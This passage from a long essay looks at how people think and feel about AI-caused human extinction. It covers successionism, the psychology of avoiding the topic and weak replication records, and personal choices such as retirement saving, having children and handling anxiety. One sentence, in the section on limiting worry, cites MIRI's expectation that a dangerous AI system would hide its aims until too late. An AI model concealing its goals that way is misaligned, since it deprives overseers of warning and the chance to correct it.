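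Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. A pandemic programme would remove a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills 80 percent of people, while an AI programme would remove a 0.5 percent chance of one that kills everyone. The pandemic programme would save 64 million lives in expectation and the AI programme 40 million, so someone with an equivalence view should choose the pandemic programme. Parfit would choose the AI programme, and anyone who found extinction uniquely bad in the experiment should do the same, because they think the death of everyone is more than twice as bad as the death of 80 percent.

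The dispute also affects how to judge a peaceful replacement, such as the slow decline in births that Shiller proposes. Someone with an equivalence view has no objection if everyone involved agrees to it and nobody suffers. A utilitarian like Sidgwick might welcome it, provided the machines were conscious and happier than we are. Some of the people most anxious to prevent extinction could therefore be among the most willing to see humans replaced.

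In a footnote, Scheffler says that a new species of nonhuman persons might console us somewhat if our own were about to disappear, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. AI systems that had learned from human books and kept up human traditions would presumably console people more than strangers from another planet would. But Scheffler doubts that we would think a new species as good as human descendants. People like to picture a future in which they still have a place, among grandchildren who remember them or in a community they belonged to, and he doubts that a new species could give them that.

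## Why people avoid the thought, and what the avoidance shows

If Scheffler is right, learning that nobody would come after us would spoil much of what people do each day. Yet many people who tell pollsters that AI could cause human extinction don't count it among the issues that matter most to them. Campaigners often call this avoidance. If they are right, extinction ranks low in surveys because people avoid thinking about it, and the ranking doesn't show the public's considered view.

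Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways this avoidance might work. Most of the supporting experiments concern smaller harms, such as hungry children or a person's own death, and other researchers could not reproduce some of the best-known results.

### Numbers too large to feel

In September 2015, news media around the world showed pictures of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* contrasts this response with the drowning of 700 refugees the following May, which drew much less coverage and no comparable reaction from politicians. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling for victims as their number grows. Scope neglect is the related failure to value an outcome in proportion to its size.

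The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, explains numbing by the way feelings guide decisions. Attention and mental images produce feeling, and feeling moves people to help. One child's face supplies an image, but a figure with nine zeros doesn't. He compares this to the senses, where felt intensity usually grows more slowly than the stimulus:

felt intensity = (actual intensity)^β, with β usually less than 1.

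In some studies of brightness, the exponent β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If people responded to deaths in the same way, 8 billion deaths would feel about 89 times as bad as a million, although there would be 8,000 times as many. This is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from studies of brightness.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, as if each life mattered less when more people were at risk.

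Other experiments suggest that people's feeling for victims begins to weaken as soon as there is more than one. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let people give up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. People gave far more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. When the statistics were added to Rokia's story, people gave her less. *Compassion Fade* reports four studies in which people felt less good about helping, and donated less, once there were two or more children in need.

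These findings have replicated poorly. Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment and found no sign of the effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in FORRT's online record of replications. Another team repeated an Israeli experiment in which people had given more to save one sick child than to save eight. With 1,835 American participants, the number of children made no difference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also did not find that an appeal about one victim worked better than an appeal about many. The 1997 work on numbing replicated somewhat better, but FORRT records three attempts to repeat its first study that found the opposite effect.

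Even if numbing were well established, it would be unclear how it applies to extinction. Slovic's experiments are about strangers, but extinction would also kill the participants' own children, and a parent who feels nothing about 8 billion deaths can still be frightened for their child.

People also respond to proportions. In one of Slovic's studies, students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98 percent of 150 people than to one that would save 150 people, because 98 percent is obviously a lot. Extinction kills 100 percent, so people who think in proportions should easily recognise it as terrible. They may find it harder to care about a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, even though that would save 8 million lives in expectation.

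Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the city of one million came closest to testing scope neglect on extinction. The comparison halved people's threshold but didn't change their priorities. Either a sense of scale has only a small effect on those priorities, or one question about a city wasn't enough to give people that sense.

### Nothing to remember, nothing to picture

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In one of their 1973 experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and most thought the list had contained more women.

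Quist, in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, follows the journalist Bryan Walsh in applying this to extinction. Nobody remembers an extinction of humanity, so the danger seems unreal regardless of the statistics. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, adds that people can fail to react even during a disaster. It cites the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving, and about 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks.

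Both accounts are arguments by analogy. The availability heuristic also seems to predict the wrong result, since people who couldn't imagine extinction happening should call it almost impossible. Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave it a median chance of 5 percent within a century, which is no lower than many experts' estimates. Films may be the reason, because millions of people have watched a machine takeover on screen, and a vivid film can make an event seem more likely than it is. PauseAI thinks films have taught audiences to expect a hero and a happy ending, so people may find the danger easy to imagine and still expect to survive it.

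Günther Anders, who called humanity "killable" in 1956, thought the difficulty was more in imagination than in memory. In *The Obsolescence of the Human*, published that year, he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. He observed that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people to death but can't mourn them or repent. He later called such effects "supraliminal", meaning too large to provoke a reaction, just as a sound can be too faint to hear.

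Anders blamed this failure of imagination on modern technology as well as the limits of the mind. A man who hits someone in a quarrel sees whom he has hit, but in a large technical project each person does a small, harmless-looking job and nobody has to picture the result. An engineer who makes a training run more efficient at an AI company is in much the same position. The result may be even harder for the engineer to picture, because a bomb-maker at least knew what the bomb would do, while AI developers mostly can't explain what their systems are doing.

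Anders had no experiments, and his claim is hard to test. If someone says she has imagined the end of humanity and decided to carry on as before, he can always answer that she hasn't really imagined it. But he thought the gap could be closed, and he wanted people to exercise their moral imagination until it caught up with what they could do. Schubert and colleagues found that reminding people about humanity's long-term future affected their judgments. This is some evidence that what people picture affects what they judge, though the reminder was about the future they would lose, not the horror of losing it.

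### The fear of death

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to something that gives life meaning and will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. Its main prediction, the mortality salience hypothesis, is that a reminder of death makes people defend their worldview more strongly. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something neutral, such as watching television. Everyone then reads an essay praising their country and one criticising it. If the hypothesis is correct, those who wrote about death will judge the critic more harshly.

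If the theory is right, people should find extinction even harder to think about than their own deaths, because it would also destroy the nation or church that was supposed to outlive them. A reminder of extinction might then make them cling to what they already believe, including a belief in technological progress.

Hundreds of studies have supported the hypothesis, but careful attempts to repeat them have generally failed. Many Labs 4, a project in which 21 laboratories tested more than 2,000 people, was "unable to replicate the finding under any conditions", according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*. The project's estimate of the effect was close to zero. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad looked for an increase in patriotism among 101 Norwegians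 and then 784 Americans, and found none.

Reviews of the older studies are less uniform. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, examined whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. They found a small-to-medium effect on average, along with signs that researchers had published their successes selectively or analysed their data too flexibly. Benjamin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature*, concluded that the effect was real but much smaller than psychologists had believed. The same team's larger review, *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), covers at least 643 studies. A critic of the field wrote in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) that this review might finally discredit the theory.

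The theory's claim that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind has survived a large test, a *Registered Replication Report* with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The thoughts came more readily straight after the reminder than after a delay. Many supporters of the theory had expected the reverse, because they think people first push such thoughts away and the thoughts return once attention moves elsewhere. The result therefore counts somewhat against automatic avoidance, at least of thoughts about a single person's death. The experiments did not concern the death of everyone, and the theory's record makes it a poor basis for claims about how people react to that.

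### Helplessness and other people

PauseAI compares learning about the danger from AI to being told that you have cancer and can do nothing about it. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who hear a frightening message judge how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they act to control the danger; otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat or thinking about something else.

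Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of about a hundred studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000). Frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also described an effective response, and without one they tended to produce defensiveness. A larger analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, also found that such advice helps, but found no conditions under which frightening people backfired. Most of these studies were about health, where an individual can stop smoking or get vaccinated. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence, so warnings about AI may provoke more defensiveness, or people may be so used to dangers they can't control that another one provokes no more than usual.

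Fear of ridicule could keep people quiet even if they were willing to think about the subject. PauseAI recalls the laughter when someone first raised extinction by AI at the White House, and quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. These are anecdotes from a campaigning group, but a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley shows how other people's behaviour can suppress a reaction to danger. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it.

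Some of the students who stayed seated apparently concluded that the smoke was harmless because nobody else looked alarmed. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold an opinion and wrongly assume the others don't. In 2022, for example, Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found that between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, but the average American thought only 37 to 43 percent did.

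Findings about climate policy may not apply to extinction. To learn whether people misjudge how concerned others are about AI, pollsters would have to ask respondents both how concerned they are and how they think others answered. Pollsters could then cheaply run a follow-up in which they tell half the respondents that 73 percent of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and see whether those respondents become more willing to raise the subject at work. If fear of ridicule caused much of the avoidance, people should also have avoided the subject less after May 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement about extinction.

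### Comforting stories

People can also keep thinking about a frightening idea but change what it means to them. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel, and want to relieve, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism spreads because it relieves this discomfort among people who both build AI and fear it.

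He lists five sources of tension. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, yet nearly everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad even if nobody dies. Catastrophe is dreadful to think about. People like to be on the winning side, and they have learned from several centuries of experience that technological progress is usually good. He expects the tension to be worst among those closest to the work.

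All this discomfort would go away if AI developers believed a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Kulveit thinks such a story can emerge without anyone deliberately inventing it, because people recombine ideas they have already come across and repeat the versions that appeal to them. The most comforting combinations therefore tend to spread, whether or not they are true.

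The arguments for accepting replacement by AI mostly use familiar ideas. If humans are cruel apes, losing them matters less. If preferring humans is a prejudice like racism, defending them is shameful. If AI systems are our children, they ought to inherit, and if their rise is inevitable, nobody is to blame for it. Kulveit quotes Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of the AI company Mechanize, who wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. He also thinks the praise of speed and conquest in Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto echoes Italian Futurism, an artistic movement with close links to fascism.

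Successionism is only one possible remedy, and Kulveit says it is less common than others. An engineer can tell herself that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first, that she has to be inside the industry to make it safer, or that the risk is small. Yoshua Bengio's account of his past fits this milder kind of avoidance. In an interview that PauseAI quotes, he said it was very hard to accept that something you have worked on for decades might be dangerous to humanity, and that he "didn't want to think too much about it".

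The evidence for dissonance in general is mixed. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task had been interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task more highly, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie, so they came to believe it. But in 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related experiment in dozens of laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion did shift towards the essay's position, but they shifted just as much when they had little choice about writing it. The theory predicts a bigger shift when people feel responsible for what they have done.

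Readers of Kulveit's post raised better objections. One thought he was attributing his own feelings to others, and suggested that many successionists assume progress is good and never feel the fear or sadness that the story is supposed to relieve. Another pointed out that few people both work in AI and accept that it is dangerous, so his account doesn't explain why anyone else would be attracted to succession. A reader sympathetic to AI successors added that he didn't work in AI and so had none of the temptations Kulveit described.

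A sharper complaint was that people have always said their opponents' ideas spread because they are convenient, and that talk of "memetics" makes the accusation sound scientific without offering any test it could fail. Others thought many people reach these views by reasoning about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that such questions are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he had in mind. That may be true of slogans about thermodynamics, but Shiller is a philosopher, and he argues for artificial replacement without mentioning heroes or history. Kulveit's account gives no reason to think Shiller's argument is mistaken.

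Kulveit's theory is testable. It predicts that among AI developers who share views about consciousness and ethics, those who most fear the technology and can least easily leave their jobs will be the most attracted to succession. If successionism turned out to be most common among people who had never worried about AI, he would need another explanation. We can't tell which is true from the applause at Daniel Faggella's symposium, because nobody there measured what the guests were afraid of.

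### Whether avoidance means that people care too little

Suppose some avoidance is real. It might still not follow that people give the danger too little weight.

People's answers about extinction are inconsistent, which suggests that they avoid thinking about it. In Coleman and colleagues' first American study, at least a third of the participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should come first but also gave numbers that implied it shouldn't. Someone who had thought the matter through would probably have noticed the contradiction. The effect of Schubert and colleagues' short reminder also suggests that many people had left out something they considered important.

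Bengio understood AI as well as almost anyone and had heard the warnings, but he says in hindsight that he preferred not to think about them. This is only one man's memory of his own motives. Still, if someone with his knowledge could avoid the question for years, ignorance can't be the whole reason others do.

A sensible person might, however, rarely think about extinction because doing so takes time and can be unpleasant, and an extra hour of thought by a truck driver or a nurse barely changes the risk. Someone who understood the danger perfectly could decide to spend that hour helping a child with homework. How often people think about a problem is also a poor measure of the weight they give it. A woman who sends a research charity £50 a month by standing order and forgets about it does more about the problem than a man who lies awake worrying and gives nothing.

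Some psychological pressures favour alarm rather than complacency. One of Kulveit's readers mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret insight of enormous importance. Another, who worries about AI, wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom might be the comfortable belief. More bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and their own failures matter less if the cause was probably lost anyway. People may also enjoy belonging to a small group that sees what everyone else has missed. These suggestions are as plausible as the explanations of avoidance but have even less experimental support.

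Inconsistent answers and avoidance are good evidence that many people have no settled judgement about extinction, so a low ranking in a poll shouldn't reassure anyone that the danger deserves little weight. But people without a settled judgement could be giving the danger too much weight, too little, or by luck about the right amount. To find out which, we have to estimate how large the danger is and what can be done about it, and psychology doesn't help with either estimate.

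### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

A man with a strange mole puts off seeing a doctor because he is afraid of what she will say. His fear explains why he believes the mole is harmless, and his brother may be sure it is cancer because he has always enjoyed a crisis. Neither motive is evidence about the mole, so they need a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer.

If people would avoid the thought of extinction equally whether or not AI was about to kill them, their avoidance is no evidence either way. Campaigners sometimes treat denial as a sign that they have touched on a painful truth, but people can also angrily deny false accusations. Sceptics who describe belief in doom as a religion make the same mistake in reverse. Even if every believer had joined to feel important, that would not change developers' ability to choose an AI system's goals.

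Explaining where a belief came from can still matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines you discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. You would no longer have a good reason to believe it, and you ought to look it up. The discovery wouldn't show that Napoleon had won, since the pill would have worked whatever happened in the battle. And if you had already read several good histories of the battle, the pill would hardly matter.

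Tracing a belief to a suspect source therefore undermines it only if the belief did come from that source, the source would have produced it whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other good reason for it. Kulveit's account gives at most a plausible reason to think that the first two conditions hold for some successionists. To show that the third holds, he would have to examine their arguments, which he deliberately sets aside in most of the post. Critics who want to dismiss MIRI's case by describing the appeal of secret knowledge must also examine the reasons MIRI has published.

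These explanations are mainly useful for deciding how much to trust a crowd. If a thousand engineers say the risk is small, and all of them would lose their self-respect by saying otherwise, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. The same is true of a thousand people in an online community who would lose their friends by becoming less afraid.

### How to tell avoidance from judgement

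An experiment could separate the two by varying what people believe they can do about the danger. Everyone would read the same description of how AI might cause extinction. Some participants would then read, truthfully, about a measure with good prospects of reducing the risk, and could give real money to it. The others would read about a measure that experts had taken just as seriously but that had failed. Both groups would learn that serious people were worried, so only the hope of doing something would differ.

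In an experiment where only some participants are told of a remedy, the most informative question would be how likely extinction is if nobody does anything more to prevent it. The answer shouldn't depend on whether a remedy exists, because the question assumes nobody uses one. If participants without a remedy gave lower estimates, that would suggest they were playing down the danger because they couldn't bear feeling helpless. If both groups gave the same estimate but those with a remedy were much more willing to pay for it, people's usual inaction would look more like a sober judgement that little can be done.

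Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay used a similar method for climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Among Republicans who read about a solution based on government regulation, 22 percent accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures, compared with 55 percent of those who read about a free-market solution. The proposed solution had no bearing on the temperature, so something other than the evidence was influencing their beliefs, probably dislike of regulation. The experiment on extinction would test whether despair at having no solution also influences belief.

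A refusal to read more about the subject would be harder to interpret, because people who dread the topic would refuse, but so would people who had calmly decided there was no point. Researchers could ask again a month later, since a single session mainly records first reactions. They should also recruit some engineers from AI companies, because an experiment on the general public would miss the people who have the most to gain from not thinking about the subject and the most power to change what happens.

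## What the belief should change in a person's own life

Two days after Jacob Coxon's warning, a reporter at Fortune complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". People who settle on a probability of extinction can still be unsure what to do, because that probability matters much more for some choices than for others. Retirement saving is a good test of how likely extinction has to be before people should change their plans, because it costs money now and pays out only later.

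### Whether to go on saving for retirement

Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened at Google, but has put nothing into it for about ten years. When an interviewer asked whether he thought there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years, he agreed. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* compares his estimate with Geoffrey Hinton's of about 10 percent and Evan Hubinger's of over 10 percent for the same decade.

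Suppose savings are worthless after a catastrophe, and call the chance of one within 30 years *q*. If the danger is the same every year, it works like an extra yearly discount on whatever the saver plans to do with the money:

extra discount = −ln(1 − *q*) / 30,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a *q* of 10 percent, this is about 0.35 percent a year, which is less than many investment funds charge in fees.

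The table applies the formula to a 35-year-old who plans to retire at 65, earns 5 percent a year on savings after inflation, and would save 15 percent of their income if AI posed no danger.

| Chance of catastrophe within 30 years | Extra yearly discount | Expected value at 65 of $1,000 saved at 35 | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $4,320 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.35% | $3,890 | 13.7% |
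| 27% (10% per decade) | 1.05% | $3,150 | 11.4% |
| 50% | 2.3% | $2,160 | 8.1% |
| 87.5% (50% per decade) | 6.9% | $540 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 10% | $220 | 0.9% |

The last column assumes that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's well-being, before or after they retire. Retirement then counts in proportion to the chance of living to see it. The best share to save, *s*, satisfies *s* / (1 − *s*) = 0.176 × (1 − *q*), where 0.176 is 15 divided by 85.

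Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent should therefore save almost as much as before. On an income of $60,000, they would save about $65 less a month. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure and expects the danger to continue at the same rate should cut back more, but still save about three-quarters as much as before.

Soares's estimate, continued at the same rate, comes to at least 87.5 percent over 30 years, for which the formula gives a savings rate of about 2 percent of income. He already has some money from Google, so saving nothing more is close to what his beliefs imply. If he feared poverty in old age more, the rate could be closer to 6 percent, but his decision would still be much easier to defend than the same decision by Hinton or Hubinger. Anyone who thinks it foolish would mainly need to dispute the estimate. Wilkins (2026) does this in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped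 Saving for Retirement*, pointing out that there is no consensus that such a future is even possible.

Soares gave that estimate in 2026, though, and had stopped contributing about ten years earlier. American share prices more than tripled in the meantime. Stopping may have been a reasonable bet, but it is an expensive one to lose. Someone who skips the first ten years of contributions to a thirty-year savings plan, with savings growing at 5 percent a year, ends up with half as much.

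Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, stresses two other costs of being wrong. The average American retiree's Social Security check is only $2,095, and a worker who stops contributing may lose their employer's matching contributions. If the employer matches every dollar, a $1,000 contribution becomes $2,000 at once. Even at Soares's rate, the $2,000 would have an expected value of $1,080 at retirement.

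Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason for not paying into a 401(k). He said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he wanted quick access to his money if AI led to an armed conflict or some other disaster. By August 2025, he expected humanity to be gone before he retired, according to Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Wanting quick access to money makes sense even if disaster is much less likely, but it is a reason to choose a different retirement account. Americans can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA, for example, at any time without tax or penalty.

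Colleagues may also influence such decisions more than arithmetic does. *No One in My Org Puts Money in Their Pension* is a personal account on the Effective Altruism Forum. A new employee in an office like that could easily copy the others even if their own estimates and salary were different.

### What savings might be worth if nobody dies

AI could also change the value of savings without any catastrophe. In January 2026, Elon Musk advised people not to save for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter", according to Fortune. He expects AI and robots to make everything plentiful. Schrager (2026) replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, though she calls herself an AI optimist and has invested in AI through an index fund.

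People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches educated people at every kind of intellectual task, also disagree about whether to spend or save. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises people in their 30s or younger that spending a dollar now is usually better than keeping it until after 2050. One commenter objected that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. A defender of the post replied that most goods would be cheap by then, so people would be short of time rather than money, and that governments might restrict what the very rich could buy. Another commenter thought savings would matter more outside the United States, in countries with no big AI companies to tax for a basic income.

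High returns alone don't show that a person should save more, because someone who is going to be rich anyway gains little from another dollar. The decision depends more on whether people with no savings will share in the new wealth. Saving is less important than it used to be if they will, and more important if wages disappear and only owners of capital do well.

The chance of abundance and the chance of losing wages can offset each other in a decision about how much to save. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the chance that everyone has plenty at 30 percent, the chance that wages disappear at 10 percent, and the chance of a future like the present at 50 percent. Suppose also that a saved dollar is worth nothing in the first two cases and four times its usual value if wages disappear. On average, it is then worth 0.5 + (0.1 × 4), or 90 percent of its ordinary value,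 the same as with the 10 percent chance of catastrophe alone. Nobody knows the right numbers, but someone who stops saving because they expect abundance has to be fairly sure of getting a share of it.

Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong readers in November, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, and the first two to reply argued against stopping. One said that fear of ending up in a permanent underclass is a reason to avoid falling into it, not a reason to save less. The other was being more careful with money to get through a period of upheaval. He argued that even someone with an 80 percent chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

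He is right, but much of that plan could wait. If nearly all the danger fell in the next two years, a 35-year-old could spend freely for those two years and start saving afterwards. On the same assumptions as before, the delay would reduce their final savings by about 12 percent. The main risk is that they keep extending the two years, as anyone whose forecasts are always a little too early may do.

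### Children, degrees and things put off

A long degree is like a pension in that the costs come first and the benefits later. Suppose four years of study cost $30,000 a year in fees and lost wages, and the benefits last for forty years of work. At an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent, the degree has to raise earnings by about $5,500 a year to pay for itself. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe within 30 years raises that figure to about $5,800, and a 50 percent chance raises it to about $8,100. At Soares's rate, it would be nearly $15,000. Few students should change their plans at 10 percent, but at 50 percent a degree they were already unsure about may no longer be worth it.

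Extinction may not be the main consideration. In 2022, Joshua Clymer took a gap year from studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia University to work at the Center for AI Safety. He told Marketplace that he didn't expect to return. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could. Students who share his view of jobs but don't want to work on safety have to decide what else to do. Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about the people who build AI, writes that the guest asked AI researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all said they had no idea.

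Clymer began with a gap year, which was a sensible way to act on a belief that might be wrong because it would have let him change his mind. Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, told Marketplace that they had stopped saving for their children's college education because they didn't think the children would go. If they are wrong, they will have to find the fees quickly, whereas any savings they turned out not to need could have been spent on something else.

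The Korineks also took a very expensive holiday that they would normally have denied themselves. It can be worth having such pleasures sooner even at a low probability, because changing the order of two purchases costs almost nothing. A couple who can afford a trip to Italy this year and a new kitchen in ten years, or the reverse, might as well go to Italy first. Illness or a breakup could prevent a later trip anyway, so AI only adds to a reason they already had. Borrowing to pay for both now is much riskier. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends taking the trip but warns against maxing out credit cards.

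The same post advises people to take fewer risks with their health, such as riding a motorcycle, because AI might soon let them live much longer. This advice depends on giving real weight to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Someone who thought only about catastrophe would draw the opposite conclusion, since they would have fewer years to lose.

Having a child is harder to assess, because the child's interests count as well as the parents'. If the danger stayed at 10 percent per 30 years, a child who would otherwise live to 80 could expect to live about 70 years. At Soares's rate, the average would be about 14. In earlier centuries, people had children even though nearly half of all children died before they grew up. But few of those parents had reliable contraception, so the fact that they had children is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

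At 10 percent, the danger is a minor consideration beside the usual ones, such as whether the couple want a child and can look after one. Most of what makes family life good is also good when it happens, so a seven-year-old's birthday party still has value even if she never reaches 40. At Soares's rate, the decision depends on whether a short, happy life is worth starting, and on whether the parents could enjoy that life with their child while expecting to lose her. People who agree about the odds can answer those questions differently.

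*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that having children is probably good despite the risk, though its writer wants to think more before having any. Postponing the decision isn't automatically the cautious choice. Having a child can't be undone, but someone who waits may become unable to have one, which is a greater risk at 39 than at 28.

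Some people compare the danger to a terminal illness. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* describes a saver, at least ten years from retirement, who would respond to a diagnosis of terminal cancer by quitting work immediately, spending more time with family, spending more on experiences and perhaps selling the house. The saver wasn't sure that AI justified any of this. The comparison is misleading for most estimates of the risk, because a patient with terminal cancer almost certainly won't need the house in twenty years, whereas someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent probably will. That person can still spend more time with family without quitting work or selling the house.

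### What therapists hear and advise

Some people find the fear harder to deal with than the decisions. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, an older discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person wrote that their forecast for advanced AI had moved about 20 years closer within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis that nobody around them shared. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped.

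By autumn 2026 therapists were hearing such worries from people outside the field. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that talking about AI had become a regular part of her working day and that even clients outside the technology industry were affected. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that when the therapist Rachel Wood asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients brought up existential concerns about AI, about half said yes.

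We can't tell from one workshop how common the fear is, and an existential concern need not be about extinction. Boston 25 News' *Survey* reports that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety in a 2026 survey by the therapy company Thriveworks. But Thriveworks sells treatment for anxiety, and its figure covers every kind of worry about AI. According to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, said that most of the distress is about more immediate things. The most common fear is of losing a job, and with it a sense of purpose. So a therapist whose client talks about the end of the world should also ask about work.

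The advice is mostly what therapists give for other anxieties. Two therapists who spoke to CBS News recommended reading less about AI and focusing on what you can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, they suggested naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. The Week also cites a suggestion from Psychology Today to separate goals from values. For example, AI might prevent a translator from becoming a partner in her firm, but she could still help people understand one another in other ways.

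All this is plausible, but it rests on clinical experience, not on trials with people who fear AI. Research on climate anxiety may offer better evidence. The sociologist Sherry Turkle told the New York Times that the two fears are alike because people feel that something is deeply wrong but that acting would be futile, and so "the depression becomes diffuse". If she is right, acting with others should help. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found some support for this in a 2022 survey of American students. Climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among students who took part in collective action, but there was no such difference for individual action. The survey couldn't show that activism protected anyone, since students who were already depressed may have been less able to take part.

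The climate findings about helplessness probably apply to AI too, because both dangers are too large for one person to affect much. Other findings may not apply, because people can observe climate change and measure their own emissions, whereas the AI catastrophe they fear may come without warning. Experts also disagree enormously about whether it will come at all. Climate activists can also join a large movement that has won some victories. We therefore can't use studies of how many people have climate anxiety, or how badly it affects them, to estimate the same things for anxiety about AI.

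### Limiting worry without denying the danger

People can limit worry by thinking about a danger less often. This differs from denying the danger, which means believing it is smaller because that belief is more comfortable. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone can read about it only on Sunday mornings and still answer "10 percent" when asked.

Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder who thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom. She felt that continuing to think about it would somehow keep her safe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that she couldn't control some things and that worrying about them would do no good. She could accept this and still think the danger was just as great.

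Some advice comes close to denial. One therapist on CBS News said people shouldn't look into AI out of fear, but could do so if they wanted to understand how it works and how it could improve their lives. This may help someone who is panicking, but a person who followed it for years would hear mainly good news. The other therapist suggested focusing on what you can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". If a dangerous system would hide its aims, as MIRI expects, that information might come too late to act on. A better rule for someone who isn't in crisis would be to limit how long they spend reading about the risk, without ruling out any conclusion, and to read a sceptic and a pessimist together.

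### Carrying on, living more now or working on prevention

Carrying on as usual makes most sense for someone who thinks the danger is small, or who can't affect it and already spends their days well. *You will be OK*, a post arguing for this attitude, predicts that AI will advance gradually and that people will be needed for at least several decades. The attitude fails if everyone adopts it, and it can also go wrong for someone whose usual life consists largely of waiting. For example, a man who puts the risk at 50 percent but plans to get to know his brother after they both retire is ignoring his own estimate.

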